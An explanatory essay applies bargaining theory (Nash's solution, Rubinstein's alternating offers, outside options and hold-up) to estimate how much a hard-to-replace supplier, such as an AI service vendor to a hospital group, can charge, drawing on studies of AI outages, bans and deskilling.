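# How much an indispensable supplier can extract: outside options, threat points and the leverage of AI systems

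## The bargaining situation and its terms

Bargaining theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how parties divide a gain that they can obtain only by agreeing. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates a bargaining situation with the sale of a house. The owner would sell for £50,000 or more, and a buyer would pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, so both want a sale, but they disagree about how to divide the £20,000 gain.

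When many suppliers offer the same thing, competition holds the price down, because a buyer who is quoted a price far above cost can go to another supplier. A buyer without a good alternative would rather pay extra than do without, so the supplier can charge more than its costs. How much more is a separate question, because the supplier also loses its income from that customer if there is no deal. The question arises with component makers, trade unions and software vendors, and with AI systems that an organisation has built into its daily work.

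The buyer's need therefore fixes only a range of possible prices. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, recall that economists for years explained where the price fell within that range by a vague notion of "bargaining ability". In papers from 1950 and 1953, the mathematician John Nash instead derived the outcome from the players' preferences, including their attitudes to risk, and from what each gets if they fail to agree.

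### The hospital group and its supplier

In this example, a hospital group runs its wards with the help of a service from one outside supplier. The figures are invented and in millions per year. With the service, the group earns 100 before paying the supplier, which spends 10 to provide it. If the service stops while the two argue over a new contract, the group gets by on manual work and earns 20, while the supplier earns 0 because it receives no fee and has no running costs. The group can also switch to the best alternative on the market, which is worth 40 to it after switching costs. Before it adopted the service, the group earned 50.

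| Situation | Hospital group | Supplier | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at price p | 100 − p | p − 10 | 90 |
| Service stopped, dispute still open | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Group has left for the best alternative | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Before the group adopted the service | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The supplier's 0 after the group has left rests on the assumption that no other customer takes up the freed capacity.

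The supplier does better with a deal than with a lasting stoppage at any price above 10. The group does better with a deal if 100 − p is more than 20, so at any price below 80. Both sides therefore prefer any price between 10 and 80 to a lasting stoppage. But the group can also leave, and leaving is better for it than a deal at any price above 60, which would let it keep less than 40.

A supplier is indispensable if its withdrawal would deprive the buyer of much of the value at stake until the buyer can replace it. Indispensability is a matter of degree. In the example, a stoppage removes 80 of the 100, which is a severe loss, but the group does have an alternative. If the group could switch within a week to an alternative worth 85, few people would call the supplier indispensable. If the alternative were worth no more than the manual work, the group could recover the lost value only by making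 a deal with the supplier.

### What each side gets without a deal

*Fallback* is the general word for what a side gets without a deal. It covers several different payoffs, because what each side gets depends on how the talks fail. Binmore and colleagues distinguish three ways: a player may walk out, a chance event may end the talks, or the dispute may go on without end.

An *inside option* is what a side earns while the dispute lasts. The group earns 20 from manual work, and the supplier earns 0. Both are rates. Binmore and colleagues point out that the payoffs that matter in a wage dispute are what the firm and the workers each receive per period during the strike. If the old price was 30, the group loses about 4.2 in a one-month stoppage and the supplier loses about 1.7.

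An *outside option* is what a side gets if it leaves the talks for good and goes elsewhere. For the group, this is the alternative worth 40. The two kinds of option can be hard to tell apart. *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* (Wickelgren, 2004) offers a practical test, which is whether a party can use the option and still return to the talks. A house seller can live in her house while she haggles, so living there is an inside option. Selling it to someone else is an outside option because she can't go on haggling afterward.

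His legal cases show that a court order to perform a contract can give the side that wins it either an inside option or an outside option. A coal company that wins an order forcing its customer to keep buying has an inside option, because it earns its profit every month while the two negotiate an end to the contract. A farmer who can force a mining company to put back his topsoil has an outside option, because each load of soil returned leaves less to bargain about, until nothing remains.

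The *breakdown payoff* is what a side gets if the talks collapse because of an event neither side chose. Muthoo gives the example of two firms still arguing over the returns from a new technology when an outsider discovers a better one. For the hospital group, the event might be a regulator withdrawing approval for the service. The group might then earn the same 40 as if it had chosen to leave, or less if the event caught it unprepared. Even when the two payoffs are equal, the theory treats them differently, because a breakdown can happen against both sides' wishes, whereas nobody takes an outside option that is worse than the deal on the table.

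The 50 that the group earned before it signed is the *pre-adoption baseline*. The group can no longer fall back on it, because the old equipment has gone and the staff who knew the old routines have moved on or forgotten them. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) describes the general process. Once the parties have made investments that lose value in any other use, a contest among many bidders at the outset becomes an exchange between few, both during the contract and at renewal. Some of this dependence is visible from the start, and some grows later, for instance as people learn by doing.

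The baseline still shows whether adoption left the group better off. At a price of 55, the group keeps 45. It stays because leaving would give it only 40, but it would have done better never to adopt the service, since it had 50 at the beginning. The same is true at every price between 50 and 60.

### The surplus and how the models divide it

The *surplus* is how much more the two sides get in total from a deal than they would get without one. A deal yields 90 in total, whatever the price, because the price only moves money from one side to the other. The surplus is 90 − 20 = 70 if the fallback is the stoppage, and 90 − 40 = 50 if it is the group's departure. A supplier's "share of the surplus" therefore means little unless we know which fallback was used to calculate it.

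That starting place is the *disagreement point*, the pair of payoffs from which a bargaining model measures each side's gain. If the stoppage is the right starting place, the pair is 20 for the group and 0 for the supplier. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) considers two reasons people settle, impatience and fear that the talks will break down, and shows that Nash's solution fits both if the modeller picks the proper disagreement point for each. Many authors call the pair the *threat point*. The name comes from Nash's theory, in which players can bind themselves to carry out their threats, and it is misleading when they cannot.

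A side's *bargaining weight* is the fraction of the surplus it receives, w for the supplier and 1 − w for the buyer. Suppose, only for illustration, that w is 0.3 and that the stoppage is the disagreement point. The supplier then gains 21 of the 70 in surplus, so the price is 31 and the group is left with 69.

Suppose the group's managers announce that they will leave unless the price comes down. A *credible threat* is one that its maker would find worth carrying out if the other side defied it. This threat isn't credible, because the managers would be giving up 69 for 40. Muthoo makes the same point with an employee who earns £65,001 and asks for a rise because another firm has offered her £65,000.

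This reasoning leads to the *outside-option principle*, under which an outside option changes the terms only if it beats what its holder would get by continuing to bargain. Watson's *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* credits the principle to Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's *An outside option experiment* (1989), which contrasts it with the common practice of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs. That practice is the rival rule, *split-the-difference*, which gives each side what it would get if the group left and then divides the remainder.

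In the example, the price under the outside-option principle stays at 31, as if the alternative did not exist. Under split-the-difference, the group starts from 40 and the supplier from 0, and the supplier gets 0.3 of the remaining 50. The price is then 25, which saves the group 6 million a year. The alternative would also matter under the outside-option principle if the supplier were much stronger. With a weight of 0.8, the supplier would charge 66 and leave the group with 34. The group could then credibly threaten to leave, because the alternative would give it 40, and the supplier would have to lower its price to 60 to keep it as a customer.

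### Value, loss and price

People discussing dependence often confuse three quantities: the value of the service (100 in this example), the loss if the service stops (80, before counting the fee the group no longer pays), and the price the supplier can obtain (between 10 and 60). Losing a very useful service may do little harm if the buyer has a good stopgap. Even when the loss would be large, the supplier may be unable to charge a high price, because the buyer may be able to leave and the supplier also needs the contract.

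How much each side stands to lose also depends on the price. At a price of 30, a stoppage takes the group from 70 to 20, a loss of 50 a year, and the supplier loses its profit of 20. At a price of 55, the group would lose 25 and the supplier 45. A supplier that has already secured a high price therefore loses more from a stoppage than its customer does, so the customer's loss alone is not a reliable measure of the supplier's leverage.

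### Hold-up and quasi-rents

A *quasi-rent* is the return on an investment above the minimum needed to keep it in its present use. *Hold-up* is a trading partner's attempt to capture the quasi-rent by changing the terms after the investor has committed. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) is the classic treatment, and it credits the phrase "hold up" to the economist Victor Goldberg.

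Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) give the example of a printing press whose owner leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and would earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere. The remaining $3,000 is the quasi-rent. A second publisher at the same site would pay $3,500 a day, so the first can push the price down by at most $2,000 before the owner switches customers. Without the second publisher, the first could push it down by the full $3,000.

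The press owner can also squeeze the publisher, and this is the case that matters for an indispensable supplier. A newspaper without a press loses money from the first day, so the owner may suddenly demand more than $5,500, perhaps on the pretext of breakdowns or high maintenance costs. Klein and colleagues call his threat to pull out the press credible even where it would be illegal, because doing so could greatly harm the publisher in a short time. They use "credible" more loosely than it is used above, since harm to the publisher doesn't show that the owner would gain by carrying out the threat.

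The supplier need not be a monopolist in the ordinary sense. It may have won the contract against a dozen competitors and gained its power over the customer only afterwards. Urgency also matters a good deal. Klein and colleagues observe that newspaper publishers generally own their presses while book publishers generally do not, and suggest this is partly because printing a book can wait. In the hospital example, the group earns 70 at a price of 30 and would earn 40 with any other supplier. Its quasi-rent is the difference, 30, and the supplier could take all of it by raising the price to 60.

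To estimate how much of that the supplier would get, an analyst must first identify the fallbacks, because every later figure depends on them. The analyst then chooses a model, which largely means deciding which fallback belongs in the disagreement point and whether an outside option only caps the price. After calculating a result, the analyst must test whether the threats behind it are credible, add the other buyers and suppliers that a two-sided model leaves out, and compare the answer with evidence from experiments and real markets.

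## Measuring what each side loses without a deal

The hospital example assumed that the group earns 20 a year during a stoppage and gets 40 a year by leaving. An analyst has to build such figures from smaller estimates that the buyer's own staff can check.

### The cost of a stoppage

The analyst starts by listing what stops on the first day. Suppose the service assigns beds, drafts discharge letters and checks prescriptions for errors. Bed assignment stops at once, because nobody on the wards knows which beds are free across the group. Doctors can write the letters by hand. Pharmacists can check the prescriptions by working overtime, but only for a while, so the analyst records overtime as a reserve and notes how long it will last.

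The loss usually grows as reserves run out. In the first two weeks, pharmacists stay late and managers postpone routine operations. By the third month, pharmacists refuse overtime, the postponed operations have become a long waiting list, and family doctors send patients to other hospitals. The invented figures below track the loss, in millions, over a six-month stoppage and average the 20 a year used so far.

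| Period of the stoppage | Group's earnings, as a yearly rate | Loss in the period | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | 60 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Weeks 3–10 | 30 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Weeks 11–26 | 10 | 27.7 | 40.0 |

More than two-thirds of the loss falls in the last sixteen weeks. A different buyer might instead have a chaotic first week and then recover steadily as it hires temporary staff and finds workarounds.

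Without a deal, the group is 25 worse off over the half-year than it would be at the old price. It loses a service worth 50, but gets 10 from manual work and saves 15 in fees. A common error is to count the full 50 as the loss.

### The value of leaving

To value the outside option, the analyst needs to know what the alternative is worth per year, how long switching takes, what the buyer earns in the meantime, and the one-off cost of the move. The yearly value is what remains after paying the new supplier, whether it provides a rival AI model or ordinary software. The one-off cost covers retraining, moving data and rebuilding connections to other systems. This cost can be high for AI. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that an application built around one model's peculiarities may be costly to "transplant" to another, but gives no figures.

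Let a be the yearly value of the alternative, s the switching time in years, m the yearly earnings in the meantime, c the one-off cost, and T the number of years over which the buyer compares its choices. Then:

outside option = (s × m + (T − s) × a − c) / T

The hospital group's alternative is worth 60 a year, but switching to it takes six months and costs 80. Until the switch is complete, manual work earns 20 a year. Over five years, the outside option is therefore worth (0.5 × 20 + 4.5 × 60 − 80) / 5 = 40 a year, the figure in the example. The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column gives the highest price the group would pay to stay with its present supplier, which is 100 minus the outside option.

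| Assumption | Calculation | Outside option | Highest price before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching takes six months | (10 + 270 − 80) / 5 | 40 | 60 |
| Switching takes three months | (5 + 285 − 80) / 5 | 42 | 58 |
| Switching takes two years | (40 + 180 − 80) / 5 | 28 | 72 |
| Six months, with the old service running at the old price until the move | (35 + 270 − 80) / 5 | 45 | 55 |
| Six months, with only two and a half years to compare | (10 + 120 − 80) / 2.5 | 20 | 80 |

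Analysts often ignore switching time. In this example, that would give (300 − 80) / 5 = 44, which is 4 too high if the move takes six months and 16 too high if it takes two years. The result also depends on the length of the comparison. Over two and a half years, switching is worth no more than continuing manual work, so a group that expected to close its wards sooner would gain nothing from switching.

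The formula treats money in five years as equal to money today. If the group pays the 80 at the start and discounts future earnings at 10% a year, the outside option drops to about 35.

Some of the four items need to be measured more carefully than others. An error of 10 in the yearly value of the alternative shifts the answer by 9. The same error shifts it by 2 if it is in the one-off cost, and by 1 if it is in the yearly earnings from manual work. Those earnings matter far more for the inside option, because they alone determine it.

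### The supplier's side

At a price of 30, the supplier loses that revenue when the service stops. The example assumed that its running costs of 10 stop too. If half of those costs are salaries and equipment leases that it must keep paying, it earns −5 a year during the dispute instead of 0.

If the group leaves for good, the supplier can look for another customer, and the same formula gives the value of that option. Suppose the supplier takes a year to find one, loses 5 in that year, spends 10 adapting the service, and then makes a profit of 10 a year. Over five years, its outside option is worth (−5 + 40 − 10) / 5 = 5 a year. A supplier with a waiting list would do better because it could sell the freed capacity almost at once.

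Damage to the supplier's reputation is harder to estimate. Other hospitals may not mind that one customer left for a competitor, but they will worry if the supplier cut off a hospital in the middle of a dispute. If the supplier's other contracts earn a profit of 100 a year and it loses 6% of that business over the cutoff, its payoff without a deal falls by 6 a year, from 5 to −1. The main example sets this payoff at 0 for simplicity. A real estimate should include these items, because a supplier with poor alternatives has its own reasons to settle.

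### Why the old way of working is no longer available

The group can't return to its pre-adoption baseline of 50 a year, because the old equipment and the clerks who assigned beds are gone. An analyst who used that figure as the fallback would put the surplus at 90 − 50 = 40 instead of the 70 measured from the stoppage, and would make the group's bargaining position look much stronger than it is.

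The group can buy equipment again and recruit clerks, at a cost and with some delay. Lost skill is less visible. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical model of how people lose skills when they hand work to AI. It rests on three assumptions: people need some existing skill in order to learn more, they learn only by practising, and they forget what they don't use. The main equation is:

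dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D is the share of tasks that people hand over. The first term is learning, at a speed set by α. It shrinks as people hand over more work and when they have little skill left to build on. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people learn a little even when they have no skill. The second term is forgetting, at a speed set by β. In a second equation, which has no manager to limit delegation, people delegate more whenever the AI's capability K exceeds their own skill, and faster when others around them are delegating too.

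Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at different levels of K, where 1 equals full human competence. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They place the threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply as K rises. They take the name "enrichment paradox" from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. For a buyer, this would mean that the stopgap gets worse as the service gets better, and both changes increase the loss from a stoppage.

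The threshold depends on random variation in the simulation. Without that variation, a fully skilled population in the same equations stays skilled until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model. They set the forgetting rate in each of four fields from a single observed decline, so that observation can't also test whether the equation is right. One such decline was a 21% relative fall, after twelve weeks of using AI, in how often endoscopists found precancerous growths without it.

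The paper's most striking claim is that the loss of skill is nearly irreversible. When H is close to 0, people have almost nothing to build on, so skill returns very slowly even if the AI disappears. But the paper's recovery times are inconsistent. The supplement gives about 2,000 time units for going from no skill to half of full competence, while the main text gives 77.8 for recovery with the same ε. Solving the equation with the supplement's values (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01, no delegation) gives about 92. The 2,000 figure seems to leave out the speedup in learning as skill returns.

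A time unit might be a week or a month, depending on the field, so 92 units could mean under two years or nearly eight. Either is much shorter than the "centuries" of practice the paper predicts for a society that has delegated for a decade, but would still be too long to help a hospital through a six-month dispute.

Other evidence suggests that using AI need not erode skill. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant raised problems solved per hour by 15% on average. During unexpected outages, the agents still worked faster than they had before they received the assistant. *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, presents these outages as evidence against deskilling. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a randomised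 trial with 211 undergraduates, found that students who could use AI learned more and kept part of the gain after they lost access, though the trial's two sessions were only about a week apart.

These results can fit the model, because the support agents still handled customers themselves, with advice. Nurses get some practice from reviewing suggested bed assignments, but none if they never see them. Even the support-agent result doesn't show how a buyer would cope after dismissing half of its agents, since only those still at work were measured during the outages. So the analyst should ask who still does each task, and how many people that is.

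### Evidence from outages

An outage removes a service without warning, usually for reasons unrelated to its users, which makes its effects easier to isolate. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compiles a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and computing providers in 2025 and 2026. It compares the outages with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs trade on price differences between exchanges. The blockchain records the release of each new trading program and every trade it makes.

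On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 82% the next day and 66% the day after. On the third day after the disruption it rose to 123%, though this was not statistically distinguishable from a normal day. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, with a 95% confidence interval from almost no fall to a 31% fall.

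Programs already running kept trading during outages. Their arbitrage trades, which exploit price differences, ran at 99% of the normal rate. Liquidations, in which programs sell the collateral behind failing loans, were well below normal, but Wu could not establish that the outages caused this.

The two results show why the list of what stops on the first day matters. If a company that uses AI to write software loses the AI, it stops getting new software, but the programs it already has keep running. Its loss grows as those programs become outdated. The hospital group would be worse off because it uses the service for work that has to happen every day.

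The blockchain doesn't record who subscribes to which provider, so Wu's figures average over traders who depended on the failed provider and traders who never used it. They therefore can't show how much a heavy user would lose. The figures also include the effect of any switch to another provider, which is right for analyzing bargaining with a single supplier.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to study US share trading. Trading volume fell during the outages, and it fell more for companies that had just published news. This shows that investors were using ChatGPT, but a fall in trading doesn't measure money lost, because an investor who misses a bad trade is better off.

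Short outages are a poor guide to long ones. People who expect a service back by the evening postpone their work and do some of it the next day, so counting all the missing work as lost would overstate the damage. But a short outage also ends before reserves run out, customers leave or exhausted staff resign. In the hospital table, an estimate based on only the first two weeks would put the inside option at 60 a year, three times the six-month average. Multiplying the loss from an eight-hour outage by the number of days in a dispute can therefore overstate or understate the total loss.

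An outage may also disable the buyer's alternative, whereas a refusal by one supplier leaves it working. Among disruptions to AI models that providers explained, Wu traces 27% to cloud services the providers depend on, which the alternative may also use. Buyers get more warning of a refusal, because contract disputes rarely begin suddenly.

### Evidence from bans

Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, and access returned four weeks later. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared software developers' work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in the four days before the ban began and the four days after. They found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of the work.

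In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban over sixteen weeks, comparing developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal (88,022 in all). They found that output in Italy, measured by new projects, code contributions and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the ban. Developers' use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4%. The researchers argue that a window of a few days misses effects that appear only as a project moves through design, coding and testing.

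Both studies are dated. ChatGPT was about four months old when the ban began, and the averages include developers who had never used it, so the 6.4% loss is weak evidence about an organisation that has since rebuilt its daily work around an AI system. Comparing the two windows is still useful because it shows how an analyst could see little change over a few days and conclude that a buyer isn't dependent at all.

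Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during Italy's ChatGPT ban than shares in less exposed companies. That is far more than four weeks without ChatGPT could have cost them. If shares trade at 15 times yearly profit, losing all profit for four weeks, or about 8% of a year's profit, would lower their value by only about 0.5%. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or further regulation, or the figure may partly reflect something else that affected the same companies.

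A later study of the same ban, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate, and that the effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-generated. Comparisons like this are closer to what is needed for a bargaining estimate, because they separate heavy users from the rest.

### Trials and the buyer's own estimates

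A buyer can also run its own switching trial. The hospital group would move one ward to the alternative for two months and record the hours, errors and earnings. This measures the yearly value of the alternative, the most important of the four items, and gives some idea of the time and cost of moving the other wards. It will miss problems that arise only when all the wards move at once and need the same trainers.

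Few trials of going without AI have been published. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to do without AI language models for four working days and keep a diary. The researchers supplied no replacement. Participants put off some tasks, abandoned others and accepted lower standards, for example by sending emails in imperfect English. One rearranged her schedule or worked overtime to keep up.

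With ten volunteers, the study is too small to estimate an average loss, but it shows how a trial can understate one. A student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due that week. A supplier in a dispute would have good reason to choose a busy period, which participants in a voluntary trial can avoid.

The cheapest way to estimate the buyer's loss is to ask its managers what a stoppage would cost. Oh and colleagues found that participants often underestimated how long their tasks would take without AI, so even honest answers may be too low. Managers may also understate the loss if the supplier might hear their answers, or overstate it if they want money for a backup system. It helps to ask how many hours specific tasks would take without the AI, instead of asking for one overall figure, and then to time staff doing a few of those tasks by hand.

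## Calculating the split: Nash's solution and alternating offers

With inside options of 20 for the hospital group and 0 for the supplier, the price can lie anywhere between 10 and 80. Bargaining theory has two ways to pick one price from that range. The axiomatic method is to list properties that an agreement between rational people should have, then find the only outcome with all of them. The strategic method is to specify who can make offers and when, then work out what rational bargainers would do. Under certain conditions, both methods lead to the same price.

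### Nash's problem and his axioms

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way. He assumed that both are highly rational, fully know each other's preferences, and bargain equally well. He measured their gains in utility, a number that also captures attitudes to risk. If a manager is indifferent between a certain 4 million and a coin toss for 10 million or nothing, then the utility of 4 million is halfway between those of 0 and 10 million.

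The unit of utility is arbitrary, like the choice between miles and kilometres, so the predicted agreement can't depend on it. Nash then added three axioms. The parties never settle on a deal if another would be better for both. If the situation looks the same from both sides, they gain equally, which Nash said expresses equal bargaining skill. And if they would choose a deal from a set, they still choose it when some of the other deals become unavailable.

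The only rule that satisfies all of these requirements is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without cooperation.

The proof starts with the deal that has the largest product of gains and rescales both utilities so that each side gains 1. No available deal can then give the two sides a total above 2, because mixing in a small chance of such a deal would push the product above its maximum of 1. All the available deals therefore lie inside a larger, symmetric set in which the total never exceeds 2. In that set, the first two axioms select a gain of 1 for each side. Under the third axiom, removing the extra deals does not change the choice.

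In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. With the values Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, and the product would fall to 56. If they could also use money, and each point of utility were worth a dollar, Bill would keep the ball because he values it more than Jack does, and a cash payment would leave each of them with a gain of 9.

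Critics have mostly objected to the axiom about unavailable deals. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In a price negotiation between two sides that care only about money, such as the hospital group's, the most either side could gain is the whole surplus, so this solution divides the surplus in half, just as Nash's does.

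### From the product to a price

At a price p, the group gains 80 − p over its earnings in a stoppage, and the supplier gains p − 10. Nash's solution is the price that makes (80 − p)(p − 10) as large as possible. The product is 1,000 at a price of 30, 1,200 at 40, 1,225 at 45 and 1,200 at 50. The two gains always add to 70, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. So each side gains 35, the price is 45 and the group keeps 55.

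An older argument by the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen makes it more plausible that bargainers who have never heard of Nash would maximise a product. Suppose the supplier demands 60 and the group offers 40. The group would gain 20 by giving in and 40 by holding out successfully, so it is risking 20 to win another 20. The supplier would gain 30 by giving in and 50 by holding out successfully, so it is risking 30 to win another 20. Zeuthen's rule is that the side with more to lose relative to what it could win makes the next concession, which here is the supplier. As Binmore and colleagues note in their 1989 survey, the rule selects the proposal with the larger product. Here that is the group's offer, with a product of 1,200 against 1,000 for the supplier's demand. If the two sides keep making small concessions in this way, the supplier ends up with 45.

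To allow for unequal bargaining weights, the analyst raises the supplier's gain to the power w and the buyer's gain to the power 1 − w before multiplying them. If the supplier gains g out of a surplus S, this product is largest when w/g = (1 − w)/(S − g), which gives g = w × S. Each side therefore receives its fallback plus its weight times the surplus, and the price is:

price = supplier's cost + supplier's fallback + w × surplus

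In the example, this is 10 + 0 + 0.5 × 70 = 45.

The formula also shows how errors in the fallbacks affect the price. If the group's fallback is 10 higher, the surplus is 10 smaller and the price drops by 10 × w, or 5 at equal weights. An analyst who based the group's fallback on the first two weeks, at 60 a year, would predict a price of 25 instead of 45. The price rises and falls with the supplier's fallback. If the supplier must keep paying 5 a year in salaries and leases during a stoppage, the price falls to 42.5.

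### Where unequal weights come from

Nash's axioms don't explain why one side would get more than half of the surplus. The equal-treatment axiom forces w to be 0.5, and without it, the other axioms are consistent with any w between 0 and 1.

The weighted formula is therefore easy to misuse. Any price between 10 and 80 corresponds to some weight, so an analyst who picks w to match last year's price has only restated that price. The inferred weight also depends on the group's fallback, since a price of 31 implies a weight of 0.3 if the fallback is 20 but 0.42 if it is 40.

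Attitudes to risk can make the split of money unequal even when the weights are equal. Suppose the group's utility is the square root of its gain, so that it values a certain gain of 17.5 as much as an even chance of 70 or nothing. A hospital group close to insolvency might have such preferences. If the supplier is indifferent to risk, the product of utilities is largest when the supplier gains 46.7 and the group gains 23.3. The price is then 56.7, the same as if both sides were indifferent to risk and the supplier had a weight of two-thirds.

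There is still a reason to begin with an equal split. In a model by the economist Eric Rasmusen, tougher bargaining wins a larger share but makes the talks more likely to break down. The side with the larger share would lose more from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough, which pushes the shares toward half. A difference in bargaining strength can still make the split unequal. To estimate the split, an analyst needs a measure of strength that doesn't depend on already knowing the price.

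### Alternating offers

Patience is one such measure. In the 1980s, economists began to model the passage of time in bargaining explicitly. *Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) sets out this work with detailed proofs. The central model comes from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982). Two players must divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other accepts or refuses it. After a refusal, one period passes and the player who refused makes a proposal. They can continue for as long as they like.

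Both sides lose from delay because each would rather have its share sooner. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the value today of 1 received a period later. If δ is 0.9, half of the pie received next period is worth 0.45 of the pie now.

Suppose the supplier proposes first. Let δ1 be its discount factor and δ2 the group's. Because the talks have no final round, the supplier faces the same situation each time its turn comes, regardless of which offers have been refused. So we can look for an outcome in which each side always makes the same proposal. Let x be the share the supplier keeps when it proposes, and y the share the group keeps when it proposes.

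The group can refuse and get y one period later, which is worth δ2 × y today. It won't accept less than this, and the supplier has no reason to offer more. The same reasoning applies when the group proposes. This gives two equations:

1 − x = δ2 × y

1 − y = δ1 × x

Substituting the second into the first gives:

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1 × δ2)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the supplier keeps 0.1 / 0.19 = 0.526. The group accepts the remaining 0.474 at once, because that equals the present value of the 0.526 it could get by waiting a period.

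Binmore and colleagues use a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton to show that no other outcome is possible in equilibrium, even if the players vary their proposals. Let m be the worst share the supplier could get in any equilibrium when it proposes first. When the group proposes, it must offer the supplier at least 0.9 × m, so it can keep at most 1 − 0.9m. If the group refuses the supplier's opening offer, it can expect a share worth at most 0.9 × (1 − 0.9m) today. The supplier can safely keep the rest, so m is at least 0.1 + 0.81m, which means at least 0.526. The same steps show that the supplier's best share is at most 0.526.

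"Equilibrium" here means a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which rules out threats that aren't credible. Without this restriction, almost any division could be an equilibrium, because a player who believed the other's threat to refuse anything less than 90% would accept 10%.

### Deadlines

The lack of a final round matters because, when the number of rounds is fixed, the split depends heavily on that number. With a single round, the proposer takes everything, because the other side's only alternative is no deal. With two rounds and discount factors of 0.9, the second proposer could take everything in the next period, so the first must offer it 0.9 and keeps 0.1. With three rounds the first proposer keeps 0.91, and with four it keeps 0.18. These swings shrink as the number of rounds grows, and the first proposer keeps 0.58 with 21 rounds and 0.47 with 22.

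A side that can make the last offer before a firm deadline therefore has a large advantage if only a few rounds remain. Yildiz, in *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration*, describes a way to impose a deadline without creating this advantage. Each side in turn submits an offer to an arbitrator, who must choose one of the two and prefers the one with the larger product of gains. Either side can still accept the other's offer before the ruling. Yildiz proves that the result is exactly the same as in Rubinstein's model, however short the deadline. With discount factors of 0.9, the side that submits first gets 0.526 of the surplus.

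The first side doesn't ask for more because the other could respond with a slightly fairer offer, which the arbitrator would prefer. If both sides submitted their offers at the same time, each would propose Nash's equal split.

### Patience and the price

The advantage of making the first offer shrinks as offers become more frequent. Suppose the supplier discounts the future at a yearly rate rs, the group discounts it at rb, and a round lasts t years. When t is small, 1 − δ2 is close to rb × t, and 1 − δ1 × δ2 is close to (rs + rb) × t. The length of the round cancels out, and the supplier's share approaches:

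w = rb / (rs + rb)

The buyer's discount rate is in the numerator because the supplier benefits from the buyer's impatience. Suppose the group is short of cash and discounts at 15%, while the supplier has ample reserves and discounts at 5%. The supplier's weight is then 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. It gains 52.5 of the surplus of 70, the price is 62.5, and the group keeps 37.5.

The group would then earn 12.5 a year less than the 50 it earned before adopting the service. It would also earn less than the 40 it could get by leaving, an option this calculation leaves out.

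| Group's discount rate | Supplier's discount rate | Supplier's weight | Price | Group keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 0.25 | 27.5 | 72.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.67 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| 15% | 5% | 0.75 | 62.5 | 37.5 |

With one offer a year and rates of 15% and 5%, the supplier would get 77% of the surplus if it made the first offer and 73% if the group did. With monthly offers, both figures are within 0.2 percentage points of 75%. The price then changes by only about 0.2 million depending on who makes the first offer, so the analyst can ignore who goes first in most commercial negotiations.

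The weight depends only on the ratio of the two discount rates. Rates of 3% and 1% also give a weight of 0.75, even though neither side then minds waiting very much. This is a weakness in practice, because few analysts can estimate another organisation's discount rate to within a percentage point. If the supplier's rate is 1% and the group's is between 1% and 3%, the price could be anywhere from 45 to 62.5. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting a single figure.

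The formula also assumes that the contract runs indefinitely, so a month's delay only postpones the gains. Suppose instead that the group will close its wards in five years whatever happens. Each month of dispute then destroys about one-sixtieth of the remaining gains for both sides, and this shared loss matters more than the difference in their discount rates. With the same rates of 15% and 5%, the supplier's weight falls to between 0.50 and 0.56, and the price to between 45 and 49. An analyst should therefore find out how long the parties expect to need each other before relying on the 0.75.

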